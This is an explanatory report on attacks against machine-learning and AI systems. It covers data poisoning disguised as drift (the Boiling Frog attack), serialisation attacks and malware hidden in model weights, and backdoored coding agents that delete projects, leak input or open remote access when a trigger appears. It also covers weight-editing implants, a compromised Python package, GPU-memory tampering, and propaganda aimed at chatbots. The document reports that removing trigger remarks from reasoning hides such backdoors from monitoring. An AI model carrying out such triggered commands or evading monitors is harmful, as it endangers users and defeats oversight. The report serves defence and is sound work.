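The result depends heavily on throwing away the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the real text in each generation's training set, the models deteriorated only slightly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers normally add generated data to what they already have, so they compared adding with replacing. In a simple statistical model with an exact solution, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it was ten times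 as large after ten. When they kept all the earlier data, the error never exceeded about 1.64 times its original size. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

Keeping real data therefore limits the damage, although it doesn't guarantee that generated text is harmless. Developers also have to know which data is real. That is easy for an archive collected before language models became common but much harder for a new web crawl.

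The insurer could create a small version of this problem in its own classifier. If it records a claim as honest because the classifier passed it, next month's classifier will learn the previous one's mistakes. Labels from the random investigations would not depend on the classifier, so the insurer should keep them in every later training set.

### Which remedy fits which drift

The agencies recommend data-quality tests, monitoring of inputs and outputs, and regular retraining on current data. Quality tests are the cheapest and work best on faults in the pipeline. A range check on the mileage column could catch a switch to kilometres on the first day, and the insurer should then convert the numbers back to miles. If it retrained without converting them, the training set would mix old records in miles with new ones in kilometres.

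When labels arrive late, monitoring inputs and outputs gives early warning of drift, but an alarm is only a reason to investigate. The agencies also suggest combining several models' predictions. This probably helps less with concept drift, because models trained on the same old claims would all underestimate windscreen fraud.

Retraining is the only one of these measures that can teach the classifier a new relation between claims and fraud, and it needs recent, correct labels. It helped in the hospital simulations. Williams and colleagues cut the average bed error from 7.42 to 4.02 by retraining every six months and to 4.48 by retraining every quarter, with no significant difference between the two schedules. In the paediatric study, weekly retraining kept the AUROC at 0.838 in 2024, compared with 0.799 for the model that was never retrained, and monthly retraining did about as well as weekly.

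Retraining on a fixed schedule may be too frequent in quiet periods and too slow after a sudden change, as *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) points out. The same is true of retraining at a fixed drift threshold. Subasri and colleagues found that updating a model when a drift detector raised an alarm worked better than updating it at regular intervals. They report an AUROC 0.44 higher than that of a model that was never updated, but a gain that large is hard to believe, because the older model would have scored at most 0.56, which is close to guessing.

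The choice of training data matters as much as the timing of retraining. Williams and colleagues retrained on all earlier visits, and the bed error still grew over the six years. They suspect that years of old records outweighed the recent changes. Subasri and colleagues got their best results by retraining on data from only the previous 60 days. A short window adapts faster, but the insurer's might contain no hailstorm claims, which would leave the classifier unprepared for the next storm.

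*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause of drift before deciding whether to retrain, and keeping a plan to return to the previous version. The insurer would need to do this even if it knew the new model was more accurate on recent claims, because the claims used to retrain it could include some that an attacker had submitted to poison it.

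## Can an operator tell drift from poisoning?

Before it retrains, the insurer needs to know whether a change in its data is drift or an attack. In the AI Data Security sheet, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies suggest that a gradual change in performance is more likely to come from drift, and an abrupt, dramatic one from an attack.

The agencies reason that drift usually starts with small losses of accuracy, whereas intruders often want a large effect quickly. This is plausible, since prices and habits tend to change over months, and an intruder who could be discovered any day has good reason to hurry.

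But the chance that an abrupt change is an attack depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the insurer notices 100 changes over several years, of which five are attacks. Four of the five attacks are abrupt, and so are 19 of the 95 harmless changes. An abrupt change then has a 17% chance of being an attack (4 of 23), compared with 1.3% for a gradual one (1 of 77). Abrupt changes are more likely to be attacks, but an insurer that treated every one as an attack would be wrong about five times in six. If it ignored gradual changes, it would miss one attack in five.

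### Harmless changes can be abrupt

The agencies' examples of drift include abrupt changes. When a mileage feed switches from miles to kilometres, every later value is about 60% higher. A merger can give thousands of employees new access rights in a single day. A hailstorm could change the insurer's mix of claims just as quickly.

### Attackers can move slowly

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed that an attacker can also imitate gradual drift. The paper studied a detector that learns a network's normal traffic from one week's data and raises an alarm when the next week's traffic looks different. The operator retrains the detector every week, leaving out anything it flagged. An attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route spends several weeks beforehand adding irregular bursts to that route, a little more each week, so the detector learns that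 large swings there are normal. The researchers named this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When the attacker increased average traffic on the route by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to about 16%, close to the 18% increase an attacker needed to reach the same 50% miss rate in a single week. Spreading the increase out kept each step small, and in the slower campaigns the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic. In the fastest campaign, it rejected much more at first, but within about a month it had learned from the traffic that got through, and the rejection rate fell to about 5% there too.

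Rubinstein and colleagues ran the multi-week tests on simulated traffic that didn't drift. They had six months of real records, but the traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently. They considered the simulation an easy case, because when traffic is changing, the detector cannot distinguish harmless drift from poisoning.

They responded by measuring the spread of traffic with medians, which a few extreme values barely affect. If 99 invoices are for £500 and one is for £50,000, the mean is £995 but the median is still £500. Poisoning had little effect on the new detector. But a method that discounts unusual records may also be slow to detect real drift that begins with a few of them, such as the first claims for electric-car batteries.

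### How much data a slow attack needs

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much effort an attacker needs to poison a simple detector. The detector averages its past records to find a centre and flags any new record more than a fixed distance from that centre. The attacker submits records just inside the limit, always on the same side, and the centre moves towards them.

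If the detector never forgets a record, each new one has less influence than the last. Let n be the number of records it starts with and D the distance the attacker wants to move the centre, measured in radii. The attacker needs at least this many records:

n × (e^D − 1)

If the detector instead keeps only n records and discards old ones as new ones arrive, the attacker needs just n × D. The table shows the difference when n is 1,000.

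| Distance to move the centre | Detector keeps everything | Detector forgets old data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 records | 1,000 records |
| 3 radii | 19,100 records | 3,000 records |
| 5 radii | 147,400 records | 5,000 records |

A detector that keeps everything is much harder to manipulate, but it also adapts very slowly to real change.

These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If he supplies only a share v, honest records keep pulling the centre back, and on average it never moves further than v ÷ (1 − v) radii. With 10% of the data, that limit is 0.11 radii. For 20 types of real attack on web servers, Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. When they simulated one attack that required 15.2%, it succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%.

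The insurer could therefore slow this kind of attack by limiting each garage's share of the training data. It would also need to limit the number of records, because a backdoor can work with a tiny share. The calculation also assumes that the average of the honest data stays the same. If honest claims were drifting in the direction the attacker wanted, the drift would produce part of the shift he needed.

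Slow poisoning doesn't always succeed. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested a neural network that predicts a signal, raises an alarm when the real signal differs too much from the prediction, and keeps training while in use. On an artificial wave-shaped signal, the researchers could train it to accept small distortions through intermediate steps. Larger distortions always caused an alarm, either on the poisoned data or on a clean sample set aside for checking.

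Some changes don't fit the agencies' distinction between slow and abrupt. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested simulated moving agents that monitor themselves by comparing their predictions with their sensor readings. The monitors missed disturbances that swung equally in both directions, because they treated these as normal. Some fragile agents failed before their own monitor could react, so the paper recommends monitoring agents from outside. Even when a monitor detected a change, it couldn't identify the cause.

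A backdoor may cause no visible change until its trigger appears, so steady accuracy is poor evidence that nobody has poisoned the training data.

### Retraining corrects drift but admits poison

Retraining on recent data corrects drift, but it also trains the model on anything an attacker has put into that data. The model can't be relied on to filter out poisoned samples. According to *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, a trained network-intrusion detector can't easily tell an attacker's altered samples from harmless drift, because both look different from its original training data.

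A change in the data can be both drift and poisoning. Bhargava's *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* describes attackers who add carefully designed harmless samples to the data, causing concept drift that leads the detector to accept the real attack. A drift alarm would be correct in that case, but retraining on the same data would complete the attack.

The best settings for following drift can also help an attacker. In the study of seven Toronto hospitals, retraining on only the previous 60 days gave the best results. Suppose a group of garages submits 400 dishonest claims a month for two months. Those 800 claims would make up 2% of a two-month training set of 40,000 claims, but only 0.17% of a two-year set of 480,000.

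An operator that retrains on whatever looks most unusual gives an attacker another way to poison the model. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, modelled a security team that could inspect only a limited number of files. A drift detector picked the files that differed most from the training data, people labelled them, and the team added them to the next training set. Although the experiment assumed that every label was correct, the attacker could still plant a backdoor by submitting harmless programs that contained a trigger.

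To benefit from the poisoning, the attacker later had to get malware past both the malware classifier and the drift detector. Adding more poisoned files sometimes made this less likely, because the retrained drift detector learned to treat files with the trigger as unusual. A drift detector can therefore partly protect against poisoning, but the effect depended on its design and the attacker's method. In these experiments, the only new files at retraining were the attacker's, whereas a real team would add many others.

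Other researchers have tried to account for poisoning when designing drift detectors. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) proposes a detector that limits the influence of poisoned records, and a score for how well detectors continue to perform as adversarial drift increases.

Operators can also delay learning. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. If that rate exceeds a set limit, the operator stops updating the detector. In their test, the normal rate was 0.1% and the limit was 0.5%. The check works because moving the detector's centre towards an attack also moves it away from some legitimate records, which then cause false alarms.

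The insurer would need to wait longer than a day, since it can take months to learn whether a claim was fraudulent. Stopping updates also leaves the classifier exposed to drift, and an attacker might keep it out of date by triggering false alarms.

### Better evidence than speed

Suppose the insurer's average windscreen bill rises from £400 to £430 over six months, and each retrained classifier accepts slightly higher bills than the one before. Under the agencies' rule, this looks like drift. The cause could be newer cars with cameras behind the glass, but it could also be garages inflating their bills a little more each month.

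The insurer can check where a change comes from by breaking the figures down by garage, account and labeller. The average could rise by £30 because all 200 garages charge £30 more, or because ten equally busy ones charge £600 more and the rest charge the same. A similar breakdown might have exposed the Boiling Frog attack, because all the added traffic followed one route. However, an attacker can spread records over many accounts, and an innocent fault such as the switch to kilometres also comes from one source.

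The insurer can list the claims that the new classifier passes and the old one would have flagged, then check who received the money. A units error should cause mistakes that benefit nobody in particular. If most of the newly accepted claims pay the same few garages, the insurer has a reason to inspect their repairs. This check isn't conclusive, because honest garages also earn more when real costs rise, and a saboteur may not want money.

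A **protected reference set** is a fixed collection of cases with carefully checked answers, which the insurer stores separately and never uses for training. An unchanged classifier should give the same answers on it every time. If the answers differ, someone has altered the set, the classifier or the software around it. The table shows how to read other results.

| Result | Likely meaning | Other possibilities |
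|---|---|---|
| The current classifier gets worse on live claims but not on the reference set | Incoming claims have changed | Fraudsters are altering their claims to avoid detection |
| The retrained classifier does worse than the old one on the reference set | The new training data conflicts with the old answers | Either poisoning or a real change that has made the old answers wrong |
| The retrained classifier does as well as the old one on the reference set | Retraining caused no broad damage | A backdoor, or errors on cases missing from the set |

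The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes in its supply-chain guidance that unexpected test results can indicate either poisoning or drift. It also warns that a comparison is invalid if the reference data is poisoned or compromised. If inflated windscreen bills entered the reference set marked as honest, a poisoned classifier would score well for accepting them. Someone who changed the labels in the reference set could also make a clean update look faulty, leading the insurer to go back to a poisoned version.

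The insurer should therefore let very few people change the set and get the answers in it from investigators, not from the contractor who labels the training data. It also has to add recent cases, or the set will eventually measure how well the classifier handles an old market. Storing these cases in separate, dated batches keeps a bad batch from contaminating the older ones.

**Lineage records** show where data came from and every change made to it. If they show that the mileage supplier changed its software on the day the errors began, the insurer has a probable innocent explanation that it can check with the supplier. An edit that nobody can account for is more suspicious. But lineage records can't settle every case, because an inflated bill that a garage submitted in the usual way would have a normal record.

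The insurer can act before it knows whether the cause is drift or poisoning. It could leave the ten garages' claims out of the next training set while it inspects some of their repairs. If the garages turn out to be honest, it can restore the records at the following month's retraining.

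## How do models, software and suppliers carry a compromise?

Even if the insurer investigated every suspicious garage, its systems could still be compromised, because other people made most of their components. The insurer downloaded the assistant's language model from a public site, both systems depend on free software packages, and it may rent the computers they run on.

### What can be wrong with a model file

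To share a trained model, a developer saves its parameters, also called weights, to a file. This process is known as serialisation.

Some file formats store instructions for rebuilding the model alongside its weights, and the computer runs those instructions when it loads the file. In a serialisation attack, someone adds malicious instructions to the file. These run as soon as an engineer loads the model, with the same access to files and passwords as the engineer has. An attacker can get a similar effect by putting malicious code in a script that runs after installation or one that prepares the model's inputs.

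Altered weights do their harm through the model's answers. Suppose a very simple fraud classifier adds 0.7 to a claim's score if the receipt is missing and 0.4 if the cost is unusually high, and flags any claim that scores above 0.5. A third weight, for an odd product code in the notes, is 0. An attacker changes that 0 to −2. A claim with no receipt and a high cost used to score 1.1, and still does unless it contains the code:

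0.7 + 0.4 − 2 = −0.9

The classifier now passes it. The insurer could find the change in a list of three labelled weights, but a language model has billions of unlabelled ones.

Attackers can also hide malware in a model's weights. The last few digits of each weight barely affect the model's answers, so an attacker can overwrite them with pieces of a program, such as by changing 0.12345678 to 0.12345912. Antivirus software may not scan the weights. The hidden program does nothing until other code collects the pieces and runs them.

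| | Malicious code in the file | Altered weights | Malware hidden in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it does harm | When someone loads the file | When the model answers, perhaps only after a trigger | When other code extracts and runs it |
| What it can reach | Whatever the user's account can reach | Whatever relies on the model's answers or commands | Whatever the account that runs it can reach |
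| Effect of a weights-only format | Prevents it | None | The file can't unpack the malware by itself, but still contains it |

### What a weights-only format prevents

A weights-only format stores numbers and no instructions, so loading the file doesn't run anything. In its supply-chain guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends these formats, as well as settings that make loading software ignore everything except the weights, and says they rarely have significant drawbacks. They are probably the most worthwhile defence for downloaded models, because they remove one kind of attack without anyone having to recognise malicious code.

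They do not protect against altered weights, because an altered weight is still a valid number. A backdoored model runs no malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as having learned a conditional instruction to do something the attacker chose whenever the trigger appears.

Weights-only formats also protect only the weights, but some models come with their own program code, which the user has to run. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) demonstrated an attack that was entirely in that code and needed no tampering with the downloaded weights. During fine-tuning, the code searched the victim's data for secrets and made the model able to reveal them later. If the insurer fine-tuned such a model on old correspondence, any password in a letter could leak.

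The loading software may also have flaws. The Australian guidance reports critical vulnerabilities in several major AI frameworks and libraries, and some of these vulnerabilities could let an attacker take over a computer remotely. The insurer therefore needs to choose a safe format and keep the loading software up to date.

### Malicious uploads and scanners

Public sharing sites scan uploaded models, but the guidance's 2025 case study found that malicious files still got through. The case study doesn't give the number of these files or the scanners' error rates, so the insurer can't use it to estimate how likely a particular download is to be malicious.

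False alarms matter a great deal on a large site. Suppose a site holds 100,000 models, ten of them malicious. A scanner that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in 100 flagged models would be malicious, and users would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

Scanning for malicious code also differs from scanning for backdoors. Microsoft has built a backdoor scanner for language models, which found 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to AI News. Thirteen clean models are too few to show much about false alarms on a large site, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would still have an 88% chance of flagging none of the 13. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the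 scanner needs the model's files, so a customer of a hosted model couldn't use it.

The Australian agency recommends scanners but warns that their effectiveness can be hard to verify, and tells users to assess them before relying on them. The insurer could at least run a scanner on a dozen models it already trusts and count how many the scanner flags.

### Backdoors in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, so altered weights in its model can do more than produce a wrong answer. The Microsoft research post *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack of this kind. The two teams have three members in common.

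Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Some training examples paired a trigger with a harmful command. The trigger was in material the agent reads while it works, such as a file, so the victim would only have to ask for help with a project that contained it. Depending on the version, the command deleted the project, leaked what the user typed, or let an outsider connect to the computer.

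The researchers then tried the agents on five public software projects that were not in the training data.

| Poisoned examples, relative to clean ones | Attack success rate on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|
| 25% | 33% to 63% |
| 50% | 84% to 95% |

Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in only one of the twelve combinations of model, command and dose, at an average rate of 5%.

An outsider who plants web pages couldn't reach doses this high. The study assumes an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process and publishes the result as a free model, like the uploader in the insurer's threat model. The amount of clean data was the same at both doses, so these results can't show whether the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples or their number.

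A backdoored model must also perform well enough that people want to use it. Planting the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary programming, so Syros and colleagues briefly trained them further to repair the damage. The smaller model's score on the TerminalBench-Lite benchmark fell from 31.0% to 24.1% with the backdoor, then rose to 35.6% after the extra training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, it recovered from 38.1% to 40.9%, still below the original 42.9%. The larger model recovered less. It stayed at about 47% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.3% before the attack, mostly because it ran out of time on more tasks. The paper's claim that a backdoored model can beat the clean one therefore holds on some of the tests, and mainly for the smaller model.

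The researchers made one backdoor work only inside a particular coding program. It succeeded there in 62.8% of trials with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger, but it never succeeded in another program. If the insurer tested an agent in one program and used it in another, its tests could miss such a backdoor.

The backdoored agents also mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning, because the training examples did. When Syros and colleagues removed those remarks from the examples, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. An operator that keeps and searches its agents' reasoning might notice such an attack. This check may not keep working, since the larger model still ran the command, without any such remarks, on 60.9% of tasks similar to its training.

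A backdoor in a model that only writes code can require far less poisoned data. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, fine-tuned a model on ten poisoned examples and got it to write code with a serious security flaw. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100. This was one person's experiment, and a programmer could still catch the flaw before using the code. A coding agent, however, may run a command before anyone sees it.

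### Editing weights without training

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without training the model. In another Microsoft project, Lazarus, researchers did this by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units from which a model is built. They chose neurons that rarely activate, so the model otherwise behaved normally. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) gives a change of date as an example of a trigger. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

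Lazarus requires permission to change the stored weights, which an intruder could get from a stolen account or a compromised storage system. A company that trains its own models is therefore exposed too.

Microsoft recommends comparing each model with the one it was built from, before deployment and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while an implant like Lazarus changes a few by a large amount. The comparison would probably be much less useful against a backdoor like the one in *Kerkoporta*, because the attacker plants it by fine-tuning. The comparison also requires a trustworthy copy of the original model.

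Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot the suspicious edits when asked to look for them. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objects in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He adds that an agent that finds experimental edits might still miss those made by an attacker trying to avoid detection. Both points are fair, and Microsoft concedes that no scan can prove a model safe.

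### Registries and cleaning

A model registry lists the exact versions of each model that an organisation has verified, tested and approved. If the insurer recorded the hash of each approved file and checked it every time the assistant started, it would detect a Lazarus-style edit made after approval. The registry must be on a separate system with separate accounts, or an intruder who can edit the model can also replace its hash. These checks can't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the insurer approved it.

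The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests altering a model before use by removing some of its weights (pruning), compressing it or fine-tuning it. This is a sensible precaution against malware hidden in the weights, which is unlikely to run if parts of it are missing or changed. For example, rounding a weight from 0.12345912 to 0.1235 destroys anything hidden in the last digits and reduces accuracy only slightly.

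The evidence that cleaning works is weaker for backdoors. In *Kerkoporta*, the smaller model's attack success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2% after further training on ordinary tasks, although this training was short and the attacker chose it. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), later fine-tuning can stop an agent from carrying out the planted behaviour while the agent still recognises the trigger. A test that finds no harmful commands after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

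### Compromised software packages

AI developers build systems from many ready-made software packages, and each package may install others. In 2024, an AI library spread cryptocurrency-mining malware, according to the Australian guidance, which doesn't name the library or give the number of victims. Mining uses a lot of computing power, so a victim might notice slow machines or a high electricity bill, but password theft is much harder to detect.

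On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public source of Python software. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the package installed a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malicious code ran even if nobody used the toolkit. The code collected passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services and for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and sent them to an outside address. The toolkit continued to work normally.

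PyPI blocked the first version, but the attacker still published the second. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, in *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти*, relays a report by The Register that someone had gained unauthorised access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation, where the company keeps the source code.

Both versions were gone in less than an hour, according to *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* in the Finnish trade publication ETN. The package normally has 192,534 downloads a month, or about 270 an hour, so there may have been hundreds of direct victims. But the code also targeted automated systems that build and publish other software, and a stolen key to one of them could spread the compromise much further. Microsoft closed the toolkit's source-code repository as a precaution, and at the end of November could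 not say when it would reopen.

Attackers can also use a familiar name. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses an add-on that used the name of Anthropic's coding agent and gave an outsider lasting remote access. Checking the publisher can expose a fake like this, but it wouldn't have helped with agent-framework, which came from Microsoft's real account.

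### Software lists, delays and least privilege

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists every package in a system and its version. With one, the insurer could find out within minutes whether version 1.26.1 or 1.26.2 of agent-framework was installed on any of its machines, instead of having to search every machine. But the list wouldn't have prevented the installation, because until somebody discovered the theft, version 1.26.1 looked like an ordinary update from a reputable supplier.

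SBOMs may also miss parts of an AI system. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes malicious "skills", sets of instructions and scripts that people download to extend an agent. The harmful part can be a sentence in ordinary English, which an inventory that covers only software packages wouldn't list. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets but has similar limits.

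A delay would have worked better in the agent-framework case. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder advises developers to install packages from an internal store of approved versions instead of the public index. If the insurer had kept such a store and admitted new versions only after 24 hours, it would not have received either malicious version. Urgent security fixes would also arrive a day late, however, unless somebody approved them early. A delay only helps if other people discover the problem first, so it would do little about a backdoor that stays hidden for months.

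Least privilege means giving each program and person only the access they need. It limits the damage from a compromise but doesn't prevent one, and it works in much the same way whether the cause is a malicious package, a file that runs code or a backdoored agent. Paulsen recommends deleting build environments after each job, using access keys that expire within an hour, and blocking connections to any address that isn't on an approved list. Blocking unapproved addresses would probably have stopped the agent-framework malware from sending anything out, since it used a single outside address. Short-lived keys would have helped less, because the malware requested new ones and an attacker could use them immediately.

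Under least privilege, the insurer's assistant could read policy wordings but couldn't run commands or make payments. Limiting privileges becomes harder as an agent gets more useful. A coding agent has to run commands, so Microsoft recommends running them in an isolated environment and requiring a person to approve the most consequential ones.

### Tampering with weights in memory

While a model runs, its weights are in the computer's memory, and someone who can change them there doesn't need to touch the stored file. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated this on an Nvidia computing platform. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, its researchers made one model give a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

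The attack took less than a minute, but the attacker generally had to be on a network that could reach either a data processing unit (a chip that helps to run a data centre) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer that administrators use to manage a server remotely). Certain security settings also had to be off. With access to the data processing unit, the attacker could read and change the server's memory.

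Nvidia said that it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist, but says they depend on how operators configure and use them. Two independent hardware experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible, and one, Joe FitzPatrick, said it was fundamentally the same as earlier attacks on computer memory. The demonstration therefore matters mainly because it shows that a known attack can quietly change a model's advice. A hash check on the stored file would not reveal the change, because the file stays the same.

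Researchers have also changed memory without any access to the management chips. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that charge leaks from neighbouring cells and some bits flip from 0 to 1 or the reverse. One flipped bit can ruin a model. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping the most important bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Researchers at the University of Toronto used a single flip to cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* (2025).

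Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits. In 2026 members of the same group defeated that defence on four of Nvidia's workstation cards with an attack called GPUThor, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*. GPUThor can also give the attacker full control of the computer. The attacker needs to run a program on the same graphics card as the victim, so the attack matters most where several customers share hardware. An insurer that runs its model on its own machines is at less risk.

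The insurer would notice a fall in accuracy to 0.1% within minutes, but would take much longer to notice a subtle change like Eclypsium's. A restart that reloads the weights from a clean file should remove the change, though the attacker could return and make it again.

For hardware, the Australian guidance recommends signed drivers and firmware (the software built into a device), firmware checks each time a machine starts, and separate management networks with their own passwords and logs. These networks address the Eclypsium attack most directly, because they make the management chips harder to reach. They wouldn't stop GPUThor, which starts from an ordinary program on the graphics card.

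### Hosted services and contracts

Companies that rent computing power also depend on the provider's security. In October 2026, intruders were active for 16 days on Brev, a cloud service that Nvidia runs for developers, and may have obtained keys to customers' machines. Nvidia replaced the keys and found no evidence of misuse, but did not explain how the intruders got in, according to *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* in Tom's Hardware. The security company Wiz counted at least nine AI developer platforms with security incidents that month. In two cases, attackers used stolen keys to run up AI usage worth about $100,000 at list prices.

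The Australian agency advises customers to put security requirements in their contracts. These can include limits on using the customer's data for training, the right to audit the supplier, arrangements for continuing the service, and a clear division of responsibilities. Contracts should also require suppliers to report incidents when they discover them.

Responsibilities can be hard to divide correctly. In 2026, researchers at Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose monitoring tool for graphics processors was open to anyone on the internet (Help Net Security, *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, 2026). Outsiders could see what hardware the servers had and how busy they were, and could crash the tool on hundreds of them. Voltage Park, the cloud provider with the most exposed servers, said that customers had installed all the copies found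 on its infrastructure. The researchers at first blamed careless configuration for the flaw that allowed the crashes, but then reproduced it with Nvidia's official version of the tool. The customers, the cloud provider and Nvidia each had some part in the problem, and a contract that only required the provider to "secure the infrastructure" wouldn't have settled who should block public access to the tool.

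A contract also can't stop an intruder, but it can provide earlier warning, evidence after an incident and a way to recover some of the cost. Small customers may not be able to negotiate audit rights with a large cloud company. The insurer has no contract at all with the stranger who uploaded its language model, so it has to rely on its own checks of the model and on limiting what the assistant can do.

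## Has data poisoning been seen outside the laboratory?

Most of the data poisoning described so far happened in experiments. Malicious packages and model files have reached real victims, but they do damage by running code, not by changing training data. There is less public evidence of real data poisoning. People have certainly tried it, and chatbots have repeated material that propagandists put online, but nobody seems to have publicly documented a hidden backdoor that reached a commercial model through its training data.

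A complete case of data poisoning needs evidence that someone deliberately changed the data, that a system took in the changed data, and that the system behaved differently as a result. Few reported cases have evidence of all three.

### Tay and the Gmail spam filter

The security company Nisos cites two older attacks as real-world examples of data poisoning, one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay and one on Gmail's spam filter. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations. Users publicly sent it racist and abusive messages, it began to post similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. But some of the worst posts came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to say. That feature involves no learning, so the case is only partly data poisoning.

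Spammers reported large amounts of junk mail to Gmail as legitimate, hoping its filter would learn to let it through. Here too, the manipulation is clear, but it is much less clear how far it changed the filter. Garages could do the same to the insurer if it let them dispute the classifier's decisions and then trained on the disputes without checking them.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites run from Moscow that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. It has no connection with the newspaper Pravda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) put the network at 150 sites that March, about 40 of them in Russian with domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. By November, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) was reporting about 182 domains aimed at 74 countries.

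Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The Decoder, a news site about AI, cites traffic data that put one of them at fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the group's researchers write only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots reproduce propaganda.

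John Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who now produces propaganda in Moscow, has boasted that his own websites had already "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence", according to UTS. The boast is good evidence of what he wants to do, but it is worthless as a measurement because he doesn't say what he counted.

Two audits tested how chatbots handle this material, and their results look very different. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports the first, by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

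Alyukov, Makhortykh and two colleagues published the second study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in October 2025. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from computers in Manchester and Bern, repeating each question because a chatbot can answer differently each time. According to UTS's summary, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited Kremlin-linked sites. The study included some of NewsGuard's questions, one of which asked whether Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social. An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, shows that the answers to that question contained no references to the Pravda network.

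The academics suggest that chatbots cite these sites when they can find little else, because of a gap in reliable coverage known as a data void. Riddle, an online publication about Russia, argues that the two audits are therefore compatible, but notes that NewsGuard, unlike the academics, has not fully disclosed its method. The audits do seem compatible, because NewsGuard asked only about stories the network had pushed, and reliable outlets may never have covered some of them. NewsGuard's 33% is therefore not the chance that an ordinary question about Ukraine will bring back propaganda, and the academics' thirteen questions are too few to establish that chance.

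The study's subtitle attributes the references to "information gaps, not manipulation", but this is a false choice, because a gap only explains why material gets through after somebody has planted it. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, describes how propagandists can exploit a data void by repeating the same terms across fringe outlets until the story saturates them.

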